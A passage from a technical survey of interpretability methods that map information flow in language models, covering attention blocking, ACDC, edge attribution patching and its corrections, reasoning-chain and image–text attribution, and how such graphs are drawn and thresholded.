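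The corrupted prompt also produced new arrows. Each name had a green arrow to itself, because the intervention changes what a token reads from its own position. These loops come from the method and are not a step in the known circuit. "Gave" now had an incoming arrow instead of an outgoing one. The team's best guess was that "gave", the token after the second "John", picks up information about that name and passes it on to the end. If so, the corrupted prompt revealed the first half of this route, and the earlier intervention revealed the second.

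### Why agreement between interventions helps

Zeroing and patching can both create false arrows, zeroing by shrinking a head's output and patching by supplying information about the wrong people. If information travels from j to i and the task needs it, both interventions should hurt performance. A false arrow would appear in both graphs only if the two different kinds of damage affected the same connection in the same direction.

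Some overlap is likely even without a common cause, since two graphs that each placed ten arrows at random among 105 pairs would share about one arrow on average. Agreement on a single arrow is therefore weak evidence unless there was a reason to expect that arrow. Agreement on several arrows that match the known circuit is much stronger evidence. The evidence for the red arrow from the first "John" is of intermediate strength. It was not on the list of expected arrows, but it appeared under every intervention the team tried, and name-mover heads could plausibly cause it.

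Agreement between the two interventions is weaker evidence when an arrow is missing than when one is present. Both interventions act on all 144 heads at once, so if one head helps and another does equal harm along the same connection, both scores will be near zero. Both also leave other routes open, so a connection with a good substitute may look unimportant under either intervention.

### A longer prompt

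The team built the tool mainly for longer prompts. They tested it on about forty lines of Python code that define three classes called A, B and C, several geometry functions, and three variables. One of the variables, bar, is an object of class B. The prompt ends with an unfinished call to calculate_circumference, which is defined to take an object of class B, so the correct completion is "bar". A model can't infer this from the names and has to combine the function's definition with the line that creates bar. The team used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, because a smaller Pythia model could not do the task reliably.

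For a baseline, they zeroed every pair of tokens in turn. They advise against doing this routinely because a 600-token prompt has 179,700 pairs, each of which needs its own run. The full graph contained two clusters of connected tokens, one around the definition of bar and one around the definition of calculate_circumference, which contain the answer.

Most connections inside the clusters were weak, with scores just above 0.1, but the connection from the variable's name to the end of the prompt was by far the strongest. A graph of the top ten arrows would have left out most of both clusters. The team thought most connections were weak because information about a definition is spread over many tokens, so losing any one of them does little harm. A good programmer could also complete the code with a few tokens missing.

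The graph also had unexplained arrows, several of which ran from the first newline to much later tokens, including one at position 564. These crossed most of the prompt, whereas the Mary and John results had suggested that stray arrows would mostly connect tokens near the start. An attention sink may be responsible, though the team did not test this.

They got a much clearer picture by treating each line of code as one node. To test a connection, they zeroed all attention from the tokens of one line to the tokens of another. Forty lines have only 780 pairs. The ten strongest arrows now showed information travelling from the two relevant definitions to the function call.

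Grouping helps because it cuts interchangeable tokens together. Suppose the model can get the information that bar belongs to class B from either of two tokens. Cutting only one has no effect, so each gets a score of zero. Cutting both removes the information, so the pair gets a high score. The effect of a line can therefore be much larger than the sum of the effects of its tokens.

A larger cut also disrupts more of the model's other computation. The team could not explain why the grouped graph had an arrow from the irrelevant function calculate_area to calculate_circumference, or why the model did better when they stopped the tokens of some other function definitions from attending to each other. The grouped graph has only one node per line, so it is also too coarse to test the team's suspicion that information about a definition collects in a token near the definition's end before moving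 to the end of the prompt.

### Shortcuts for long prompts

The team devised three ways to avoid testing every pair. All three skip tests that seem unlikely to show an effect, so they can miss arrows, but a full search would also have measured every arrow they find.

Backtracking starts from the last token, where the model makes its prediction. It tests every connection into that token, keeps the sources whose scores pass a threshold, and then tests the connections into those sources. In the Mary and John sentence, the first round takes 13 tests. If it keeps only "Mary" and the second "John", the next round takes 10. If that round keeps the first "John" and "went", testing the connections into them takes another 7. The total is 30 tests instead of 91, because backtracking skips connections into tokens such as "the" and "store".

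However, backtracking stops at a weak link and misses everything before it. If two tokens deliver the same information to the end, both may fall below the threshold, and backtracking will not trace where they got it. The code prompt had many such weak links. A threshold that ignores negative scores would also drop the red arrow from the first "John" and anything that feeds into it.

Bisecting splits the prompt into two halves and measures the connection between them, then splits each half again. It tests smaller pieces from different halves only if the connection between the halves was strong enough. The team also combined bisecting with backtracking, using it to search for the sources of each important token.

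Bisecting works better when information is duplicated, because it removes many tokens at once, but positive and negative effects can cancel out. If one connection between two halves has a score of +0.6 and another has −0.5, the total may be close to 0.1, and the search stops before it finds either. This is a particular problem for graphs meant to show both helpful and harmful connections. Dividing the text into equal halves can also split a sentence or a function.

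Splitting avoids that by dividing the text at natural boundaries, for example at newlines first and then at full stops. This method produced the line-by-line graph of the Python code. Splitting has the same problem with cancellation, and the analyst must choose boundaries that match how the model groups information. Newlines suit Python, where a line usually holds one statement, but in ordinary prose a single fact may run across several sentences.

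### Arrows between sentences of reasoning

Larger units are especially useful for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) drew connections between sentences in 20 such chains, written by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The chains averaged 144 sentences and came from ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect attempt at each.

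For each sentence, they stopped all later tokens from attending to it, in every head and layer. They kept the rest of the text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. The score for the connection from sentence i to sentence j is:

score(i → j) = average over the tokens of j of log KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the normal ones. A single run with one sentence hidden gives that sentence's score for every later sentence, so a chain of 144 sentences needs 144 altered runs rather than one for each of its 10,296 pairs.

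In *Thought Anchors*, an arrow from sentence 12 to sentence 43 shows an effect on the words of sentence 43, whereas every score in the 2023 graphs measures an effect on the final prediction, whichever two tokens the arrow connects. The *Thought Anchors* score has no sign, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and not whether the change helped. Darker red in the published matrix of scores only means a larger effect.

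Bogdan and colleagues also measured connections in a way that does give a sign. They had the model continue from a given point 100 times with a sentence in place, compared this with continuations in which a sentence of different meaning took its place, and checked how often a particular later sentence appeared:

importance(i → j) = P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i replaced)

A sentence counted as appearing if the continuation contained one with a very similar meaning. The score is positive if sentence i makes sentence j more likely and negative if it makes j less likely. It does not measure whether j is a good step.

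The two methods' scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 chains, but the correlation averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The scores should differ somewhat, because replacing a sentence lets the model write a different argument afterwards, while hiding it leaves the later text unchanged. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that hiding a sentence takes the model outside its normal operating conditions.

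In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, and in sentence 12 it decided to check this. A second method gave 19, and around sentence 43 the model noticed the conflict. It returned to the problem in sentence 65 and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. The strongest links included 12 → 43, 43 → 65 and 12 → 66, which match how the model questioned its answer, found a conflict and resolved it.

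Such a close match may be unusual. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labelled how the steps in reasoning chains relate to each other as text, such as which earlier steps are premises for a conclusion. It compared these labels with attention-suppression scores for the model QwQ-32B on competition maths problems. The scores predicted the labelled links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to its nearest predecessors.

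The mismatch shows that an arrow between two sentences is poor evidence that one follows logically from the other. The scores could still measure the model accurately, because the labels describe how an argument reads. Short arrows are the least informative, because nearby sentences tend to score highly anyway.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a score closer to the original recipe. They delete each earlier sentence from the text and measure the change in the log probability of a later sentence exactly as the model wrote it. Unlike KL divergence, this score ignores changes in the probabilities of words the model did not write. The score can be positive or negative, so a graph could show it in green and red.

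To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the sentences that each method ranked as most important to a later sentence, and measured how far the later sentence's log probability fell. Their score did better than the *Thought Anchors* score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of maths word problems, its advantage over the better of two versions of the *Thought Anchors* score ranged from 3% to 19%. But the comparison favours their method, because the test uses the same kind of deletion and the same measure of success as their score.

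### Arrows between pictures and text

Models that answer questions about pictures turn the image into a series of tokens and usually place them before the question. An image may take up hundreds of tokens, so researchers often reduce the graph to three nodes, one each for the image, the question and the final token. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between these groups in LLaVA-family models, nine layers at a time.

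In LLaVA-1.5-13b, stopping the question from attending to the image in the first few layers lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of about 60%. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21% on four of the six types of question. The first drop came mainly from parts of the image not mentioned in the question, and the second from the objects the question was about. Stopping the final token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers, while stopping it from attending to the image had little effect. The graph therefore has an arrow from the image to the question and another from the question to the answer, with almost nothing going directly from the image to the answer.

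Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that this kind of graph can leave out a connection that the model normally uses. They blocked attention in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on natural images:

| Task | Image → final token | Image → question | Question → final token |
|---|---|---|---|
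| Name an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Say how two objects are placed | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Say where an object is | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

These are changes after blocking, so their signs are the reverse of those of effect scores. A drop of 34.9 points would become a thick green arrow, and a gain of 3.6 points a thin red one. The gain of 1.4 points on a set of 146 images is two more correct answers, which is too small a difference to justify a colour.

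Salazar and colleagues also ran the model on one image while giving the question's tokens the internal states they would have with a different image. When the task was to name an object, the answer matched the image, not the altered question tokens, 96.7% of the time. The model was therefore using the direct connection from the image, contrary to what the earlier evidence suggested. When the task was about the placement of two objects, the answer followed the question tokens 91.4% of the time.

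The model can name objects without the direct connection because the question tokens hold a second copy of the information. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise but kept the question tokens' original states, the model still correctly named 81.9% of the objects in natural images. Blocking attention therefore tests whether the model needs a connection, while patching from another image tests whether the model normally uses that connection. When two interventions give different results for the same arrow, one may have disrupted other computations, but both results may also be correct because the interventions test different things.

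*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studies how models that process images and text judge whether an input is safe. It uses pairs of inputs that differ in one word, and blocks two connections separately and then together. Stopping the final token from attending to that word left at least 92% of the difference between the model's judgements of the two inputs. Stopping it from attending to the text after the word left 18–51% in the layers that mattered most, and blocking both left 12–20%. The direct connection carries some information, but its effect shows only when the route through the later text is also blocked.

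The choice of metric can hide connections as well. In *From Vision to Language* (2026), models choose between a correct and an incorrect caption for a video while attention from certain caption words to the video is blocked. The paper reports the change in log probability for each caption separately, and in Qwen2.5-VL the blocking strongly affected both. A difference between the two scores, like the one in the Mary and John example, would cancel any change they shared.

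In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) give an example with both helpful and harmful connections. They studied Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. A marker token in front of each option collects the information used to score that option. To find out whether the model relies on the name or the description, they moved each name to another option's description and scored answers by the description. One fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 67% of 320 sampled questions.

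Stopping each marker from attending to its option's name in four middle layers cut this to 16%. Blocking attention to the descriptions made the model follow the names more often. On the altered questions, the arrow from name to marker would therefore be red and the arrow from description to marker green. On questions with the original names, accuracy stayed at about 90% when attention to the names was blocked, so the arrow from name to marker would hardly be visible.

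Khan and colleagues also trained a version of the model on options with shuffled and meaningless names. This version followed the name only 11% of the time, and blocking the names lowered that to about 5%. When they blocked the descriptions instead, the model again followed the name in more than half of the cases. The connection from the name still worked, but the description normally outweighed it, so a graph made by cutting one connection at a time would show only a faint arrow from the name.

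## Finding and drawing the important connections among model components

An arrow between two words combines the work of every attention head in the model. To see which heads are responsible, researchers need a graph of components, which has far more edges to test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, even with one node for each component rather than a separate node at each token position. Of these, 31,320 enter attention heads, because each of the 144 heads has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input can receive from the token embeddings and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. Another 1,014 edges enter the MLPs, and 157 enter the final logits.

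Testing every edge separately takes 32,491 runs, each on a set of prompts. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so larger models need far more runs.

### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output:

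1. Start with a working graph H that contains every edge of the full model G.
2. Sort the components so that the output comes first and the earliest layer last.
3. Take the next component v and go through the edges that enter it.
4. For each edge w → v, run the model on the clean prompts, with corrupted values on that edge and on every edge deleted so far.
5. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the predictions in this run. Delete the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than τ. Otherwise restore it.
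6. Stop when no components are left. The remaining edges are the circuit.

The test in step 5 is:

KL(G ‖ H without w → v) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.050. If deleting an edge raises the divergence to 0.053, the edge stays deleted, and 0.053 becomes the baseline for the next test. If deleting the next edge raises it to 0.120, that edge is restored. An edge also stays deleted if deleting it lowers the divergence.

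Each test therefore depends on the earlier ones. Suppose either of two heads can pass on the name "Mary". Cutting one alone has no effect, so ACDC deletes whichever it tests first. The other then becomes indispensable, so the finished graph shows only the route tested second. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones, and report one task on which the order changed the result. Small increases in divergence can also add up. A thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.001 would each fall below a threshold of 0.01, but together they raise it by 1.

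ACDC's best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers had already traced the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit and together covered all five of its component types, but this doesn't show that ACDC found every edge.

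ACDC's other results depended heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when activations were replaced with corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly when they were replaced with zeros. On the IOI task, it did worse with the logit difference instead of KL divergence, and it tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

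### Estimating every edge at once

A much faster approach is to estimate each edge's effect from the model's gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as an internal value changes. Neel Nanda proposed this approximation, called attribution patching, in 2023. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges, in a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

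Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let e be the vector that travels along an edge. The quantity to estimate is the edge's effect score:

effect score = M(clean run) − M(clean run with e corrupted)

If M changed in a straight line as e moved from its clean to its corrupted value, the gradient at the clean value would predict the whole change:

M(clean run with e corrupted) ≈ M(clean run) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂M/∂e

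Rearranging gives:

effect score ≈ (e_clean − e_corrupted) · ∂M/∂e

For an edge from component u to component v, e is the output of u, and the gradient is taken with respect to the relevant input of v.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and a head outputs (2, −1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 0) on the corrupted one. The difference is (1.5, −1). If the gradient at a name-mover head's query input is (0.8, 0.3), the edge's estimated score is 1.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.9, so corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.9. If another head's difference is (−0.5, 1), its score is −0.1, which suggests a slightly harmful edge.

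The method is fast because edges share these values. A run on the corrupted prompt gives every corrupted output, a run on the clean prompt gives every clean output, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders and 445 inputs that can receive from them, connected by 32,491 edges, and each edge then needs only one short multiplication.

The estimates are not very accurate. Syed and colleagues compared them with true patching effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. Still, EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that this comparison depends more on ranking edges correctly than on getting their sizes right. But in a drawing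 where thickness represents size, a thick arrow may be an overestimate.

Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the Python task, this combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

### When the gradient is flat

EAP can also give a near-zero score to an important edge. Suppose a name-mover head can attend only to "Mary" or "John". Its attention score for "Mary" is 5 higher than its score for "John" on the clean prompt and 1 lower on the corrupted prompt. Softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.993 on the clean prompt and 0.269 on the corrupted one, a drop of 0.72.

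The softmax curve is almost flat where the attention weight is 0.993. Its gradient there is about 0.0066, so multiplying by a drop of 6 in the score gives an estimated fall of only 0.04 in the weight. This problem, called saturation, makes the connection look unimportant because the head already puts nearly all its attention in one place.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean states. In this example, the gradients at five evenly spaced points are 0.248, 0.159, 0.064, 0.021 and 0.007. Their average is 0.100, so the estimated fall is 0.60, much closer to the true 0.72.

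In a real model, the points are blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, which the model processes as if they were ordinary inputs:

score(u → v) ≈ (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (1/m) Σₖ gradient at v for blend k

Blend k is k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which needs five forward and backward passes. Averaging over the blends also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. In an unaltered clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

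To compare the methods on six tasks, Hanna and colleagues kept the clean values on the selected edges, corrupted all the others, and measured faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted baseline) / (clean baseline − corrupted baseline)

EAP-IG equalled or beat EAP on every task. EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement, in which the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Its circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. But on the IOI task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on true patching scores soon passed 0.8.

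The blends may matter less than this suggests. A simpler version, which averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, did worse than EAP-IG only on subject–verb agreement.

Researchers have since proposed other corrections. Li and Subramani describe relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether exact measurements of a few effects can correct the estimates for the rest. It also warns that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from them will reproduce the model's behaviour.

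### Heads that matter mainly as a group

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) reports an example of this in the IOI circuit. With only about 6% of GPT-2 small's edges kept, EAP lost some of the S-inhibition heads, which stop the name-movers from attending to "John". Gu and colleagues attribute this to the heads working together, which leaves each with a low score of its own. Saturation may also contribute, because the heads act through the name-movers' attention scores.

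Edge pruning is an alternative that gives every edge a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The aim is to set most values to zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. Barez and colleagues report that such methods usually find smaller circuits than patching or attribution does but need much more computation.

Gu and colleagues first used EAP with a generous threshold to narrow the search, then used edge pruning to choose among the remaining edges. The table shows their results on the IOI task, with accuracy measured against the manual circuit.

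| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference of the circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The combined method kept all four S-inhibition heads and took 46% less time than edge pruning alone. This result comes from one task on one small model, and EAP would presumably have kept more of the heads with a less severe cut-off.

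### Comparing the methods

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods with a public leaderboard and a private test set, scores circuits of many sizes because a comparison at one size can favour whichever method suits that size. It plots how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on a task as the number of components grows, and takes the area under the curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a competition that used this benchmark.

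Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared six methods on the IOI task using CircuitKIT, a software library that provides thirteen such methods through one interface. Three of the six are new to this section. EAP-GP resembles EAP-IG but chooses its intermediate points to avoid flat regions. IBCircuit learns which components to keep. CD-T splits each internal value into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the model. IBCircuit and CD-T need no corrupted prompts.

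| Method | Performance recovered, other components corrupted | Performance recovered, other components zeroed | Known heads among the top 15 components | Time, including evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 seconds |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 seconds |
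| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 seconds |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because each circuit kept about 70% of the model's components, far too many for a readable diagram. ACDC was also at a disadvantage because it selects edges. Seth and colleagues attribute its poor scores to having to convert that selection into a fixed number of components.

CD-T's circuit performed well even though none of its top 15 components was a known attention head. Twelve of the 15 were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had left largely unexplained, so the lack of overlap may reflect the limits of their manual circuit as much as those of CD-T. Two diagrams of the same task can therefore look completely different and both pass a performance test.

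Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default. It is a reasonable choice for a first graph because it is fast and its results overlap with the known circuit, but the important edges still need to be checked with actual patching.

### Graphs drawn without interventions

All methods that compare clean and corrupted values need matched pairs of prompts. These pairs are hard to construct for ordinary text and, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, for behaviour that takes several steps. Some graphs don't need pairs because they are built using only the values from one normal run.

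*Information Flow Routes* starts from the fact that each state of the residual stream is a sum of vectors. It gives each vector a share of the credit according to how close it is to the total. If y is the sum of z₁, z₂ and so on, then:

proximity(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

importance(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) / sum of all the proximities

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to (3, 1), whose size is 4. Their distances from the total are 1, 3 and 4, so their proximities are 3, 1 and 0, and their importances are 75%, 25% and 0%.

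The method starts with the final vector at the last position and keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold. It then repeats this for the sources of those edges, working down through the layers. On 50 IOI prompts this took 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes reported for ACDC. The paper describes the method as about 100 times faster than patching.

The graphs for the IOI task contained most of the known heads, along with several others that were active on almost every prompt. Subtracting the results for sentences with three different names removed these general-purpose heads. The previous-token heads were important for both kinds of sentence, so they are part of the route to "Mary" but are not specific to the task.

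This method is faster, but it misses some effects. Importance is never negative, so the graphs can't show which edges are harmful. Importance also measures a vector's share of the next sum, not its effect on the answer. A negative name-mover head can therefore have high importance because it adds a large vector, even though that vector lowers the logit of "Mary". And because the method treats attention weights as fixed, it doesn't measure the main function of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name-movers attend.

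The tool *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) recovers some of the missing information by labelling each node with a word. It multiplies the node's vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there, and displays the token with the highest score. To keep the graph small, it draws only the edges with the largest attention weights or neuron activations, and drops nodes that have no edges left.

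On the Mary and John sentence, VISIT's graph of layer 10 contains a negative name-mover head that ranks "Mary" last of all tokens. The layer's combined attention output favours "John" and gives "Mary" a probability of only about 2%, but "Mary" has almost 93% after the model adds this output to the residual stream. The node labels show the head's negative role without any intervention, but they don't show how much the final answer depends on it.

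*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) uses a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band represents an amount of flow. It works down from the output, dividing the flow between each attention or MLP block and the residual stream according to the lengths of their vectors. It then divides the attention block's flow among the earlier tokens by average attention weight. A token with a high attention weight and a tiny value vector, such as an attention sink, therefore gets a wide band that carries little information.

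Brunello and colleagues' main example is a model that reversed the digits of 13843234 incorrectly, writing "43234381", with the 8 and the last 3 swapped. An MLP block in layer 29 had favoured the correct 8, but the diagram gave that block 1.7% of the flow, compared with at least 1.8% for others in the layer. Such a small difference hardly explains the error. When they inserted the vector for "8" into the model, the model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end.

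### Choosing which edges to draw

Once every edge has a score, the analyst has to choose a few edges to draw. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better on the task, but it would leave out the negative name-movers.

Absolute scores omit the sign of each edge's effect, so software that saves only these can't colour the arrows by sign afterwards. *Beyond Patching* describes scoring whole components by adding up the absolute scores of their edges. With this method, a head with one edge of +1 and another of −1 scores 2 and gets a large node, though its net effect may be close to zero.

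Keeping the n highest-scoring edges can also leave gaps in the graph. The scores below are invented, and the task is to choose four edges.

| Edge | Score | Four highest scores | Search from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| name-mover → logits | 2.0 | kept | kept |
| duplicate-token → S-inhibition | 1.1 | kept | kept |
| previous-token → induction | 1.0 | kept | left out |
| S-inhibition → name-mover | 0.9 | kept | kept |
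| token embeddings → duplicate-token | 0.8 | left out | kept |
| induction → S-inhibition | 0.4 | left out | left out |

If only the four highest-scoring edges are kept, the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head is a dead end, because the induction head has no path to the output. Most software removes such dead ends. Hanna and colleagues also remove components that receive no input from the rest of the circuit, since these would have only corrupted values as input. Here that rule removes the duplicate-token head, then the S-inhibition head, then the name-mover, until nothing is left. EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement disappeared in the same way at 100 and 200 edges.

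The last column shows a method that avoids most of this. It starts with the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the graph. Every component in the graph therefore has a path to the output, but not necessarily one from the input. In this example, the method finds a complete path but leaves out an edge with a score of 1.0. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits by corrupting all the edges outside them, and found that this method gave more faithful circuits than simply taking the highest-scoring edges.

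### Merging positions, heads and prompts

Most component graphs have one node for each head, covering all token positions. This merges about 590,000 edges into about 32,000 and lets researchers average over sentences in which the names appear in different orders. However, an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name-mover no longer shows where in the sentence the connection matters. Opposite effects at different tokens can also cancel, which may remove the edge from the graph.

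Averaging over prompts has the same effect. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a whole task, which come from averaging scores over many examples to reduce noise. If a head helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the rest, its average signed score is zero. Averaging the absolute scores keeps the head but doesn't show whether it helps or harms.

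*Information Flow Routes* instead keeps the token positions separate and adds up the importance of all the heads that connect the same two tokens in a layer. How finely a graph divides the model also affects which components seem important. The paper notes that MLP blocks tend to score higher than attention heads, because it splits each attention block into heads but leaves each MLP whole. A single threshold for both therefore favours MLPs, and the paper suggests that separate thresholds are possible.

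### Colour, thickness and sliders

Colours have no standard meaning in these diagrams. In Conmy and colleagues' picture of GPT-2 small, red marks the edges that belong to the IOI circuit, most of which are helpful, so a reader used to the green and red arrows between tokens could misread it. The picture of the whole model also omits every edge that skips a layer, including many of the direct connections that the residual stream makes possible.

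The LM Transparency Tool (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), which is built on information flow routes, uses colour to show the type of operation, as do InTraVisTo and CircuitKIT.

| Diagram | Meaning of colour | How it shows importance |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC's IOI circuit | red edges belong to the circuit | thickness of edges |
| VISIT | how highly a node ranks the model's final prediction | width of edges |
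| InTraVisTo | attention, MLP or residual stream | width of bands |
| LM Transparency Tool | attention edge or MLP block | a minimum set by the user, with details on clicking |
| CircuitKIT | type of component | size of nodes and opacity of edges |

Only VISIT's colours show whether a component favours the answer, and they describe the component's own vector rather than the effect of removing it. CircuitKIT's style of graph uses colour to label component types, so to show helpful and harmful edges in it, an analyst would have to stop using colour for component types or mark the sign another way.

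Line thickness can also mean different things. InTraVisTo multiplies the shares down the layers, so a band's width represents a share of the total flow into the output. In *Information Flow Routes*, an edge's importance is its share of the next vector only. If three successive edges have importances of 30%, 20% and 10%, multiplying them gives 0.6% for the whole path, but each edge on its own exceeds a threshold of 4%.

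The paper uses a threshold of 4% for its graph of the Mary and John sentence. In the LM Transparency Tool, users can change the threshold and watch the graph become denser or sparser. Because the tool traces routes down from the output, a small change can have a large effect. If the edge from "Mary" to the final "to" has an importance of 6% in one of the last layers, raising the threshold from 4% to 7% removes that edge and every earlier edge whose only route to the output passed through it.

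Clicking on an attention edge shows which head contributes most to it, which partly makes up for merging the heads. The tool can also switch between predictions at different positions in the text. In one example with the small model DistilGPT2, the same settings produced wide routes for some tokens and narrow ones for others, so a threshold that suits one prediction may hide most of another's route or make it unreadable.

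CircuitKIT exports its graphs as web pages with a slider for the minimum edge score and a control for the components it has pruned. It can also show two circuits side by side. This is useful because, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes, researchers usually report a circuit as one fixed object even though it depends on the threshold, the metric and the prompts. Readability is still a problem, and Seth and colleagues used a model with only five layers for the printed example in their paper.

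## Graphs of learned features

In a component graph, a node's label usually gives only the component's location. "Head 9.9" identifies an attention head in GPT-2 small but doesn't describe what the head does, and one head can do different jobs on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives an example from the indirect object task. Head 9.9 is a name-mover whichever name comes first, but what directs its attention changes with the order. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the paper labels "second item in a parallel pair". This signal doesn't help when the correct name comes first, so head 9.9 then relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

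Whole layers perform even more functions than heads, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to find features, which are directions in the model's internal values that tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a word that follows "Aunt".

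*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features as the nodes of an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. The Anthropic researchers studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

### From neurons to transcoders

The sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for finding features. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. This labels the model's states but not the computation between them, because features in one layer still affect features in the next through the MLP's nonlinear function. A transcoder is a trained substitute for the MLP. It learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using many features of which only a few are active at once.

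Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k → ℓ) · a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the true MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

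loss = Σ over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ over features of tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

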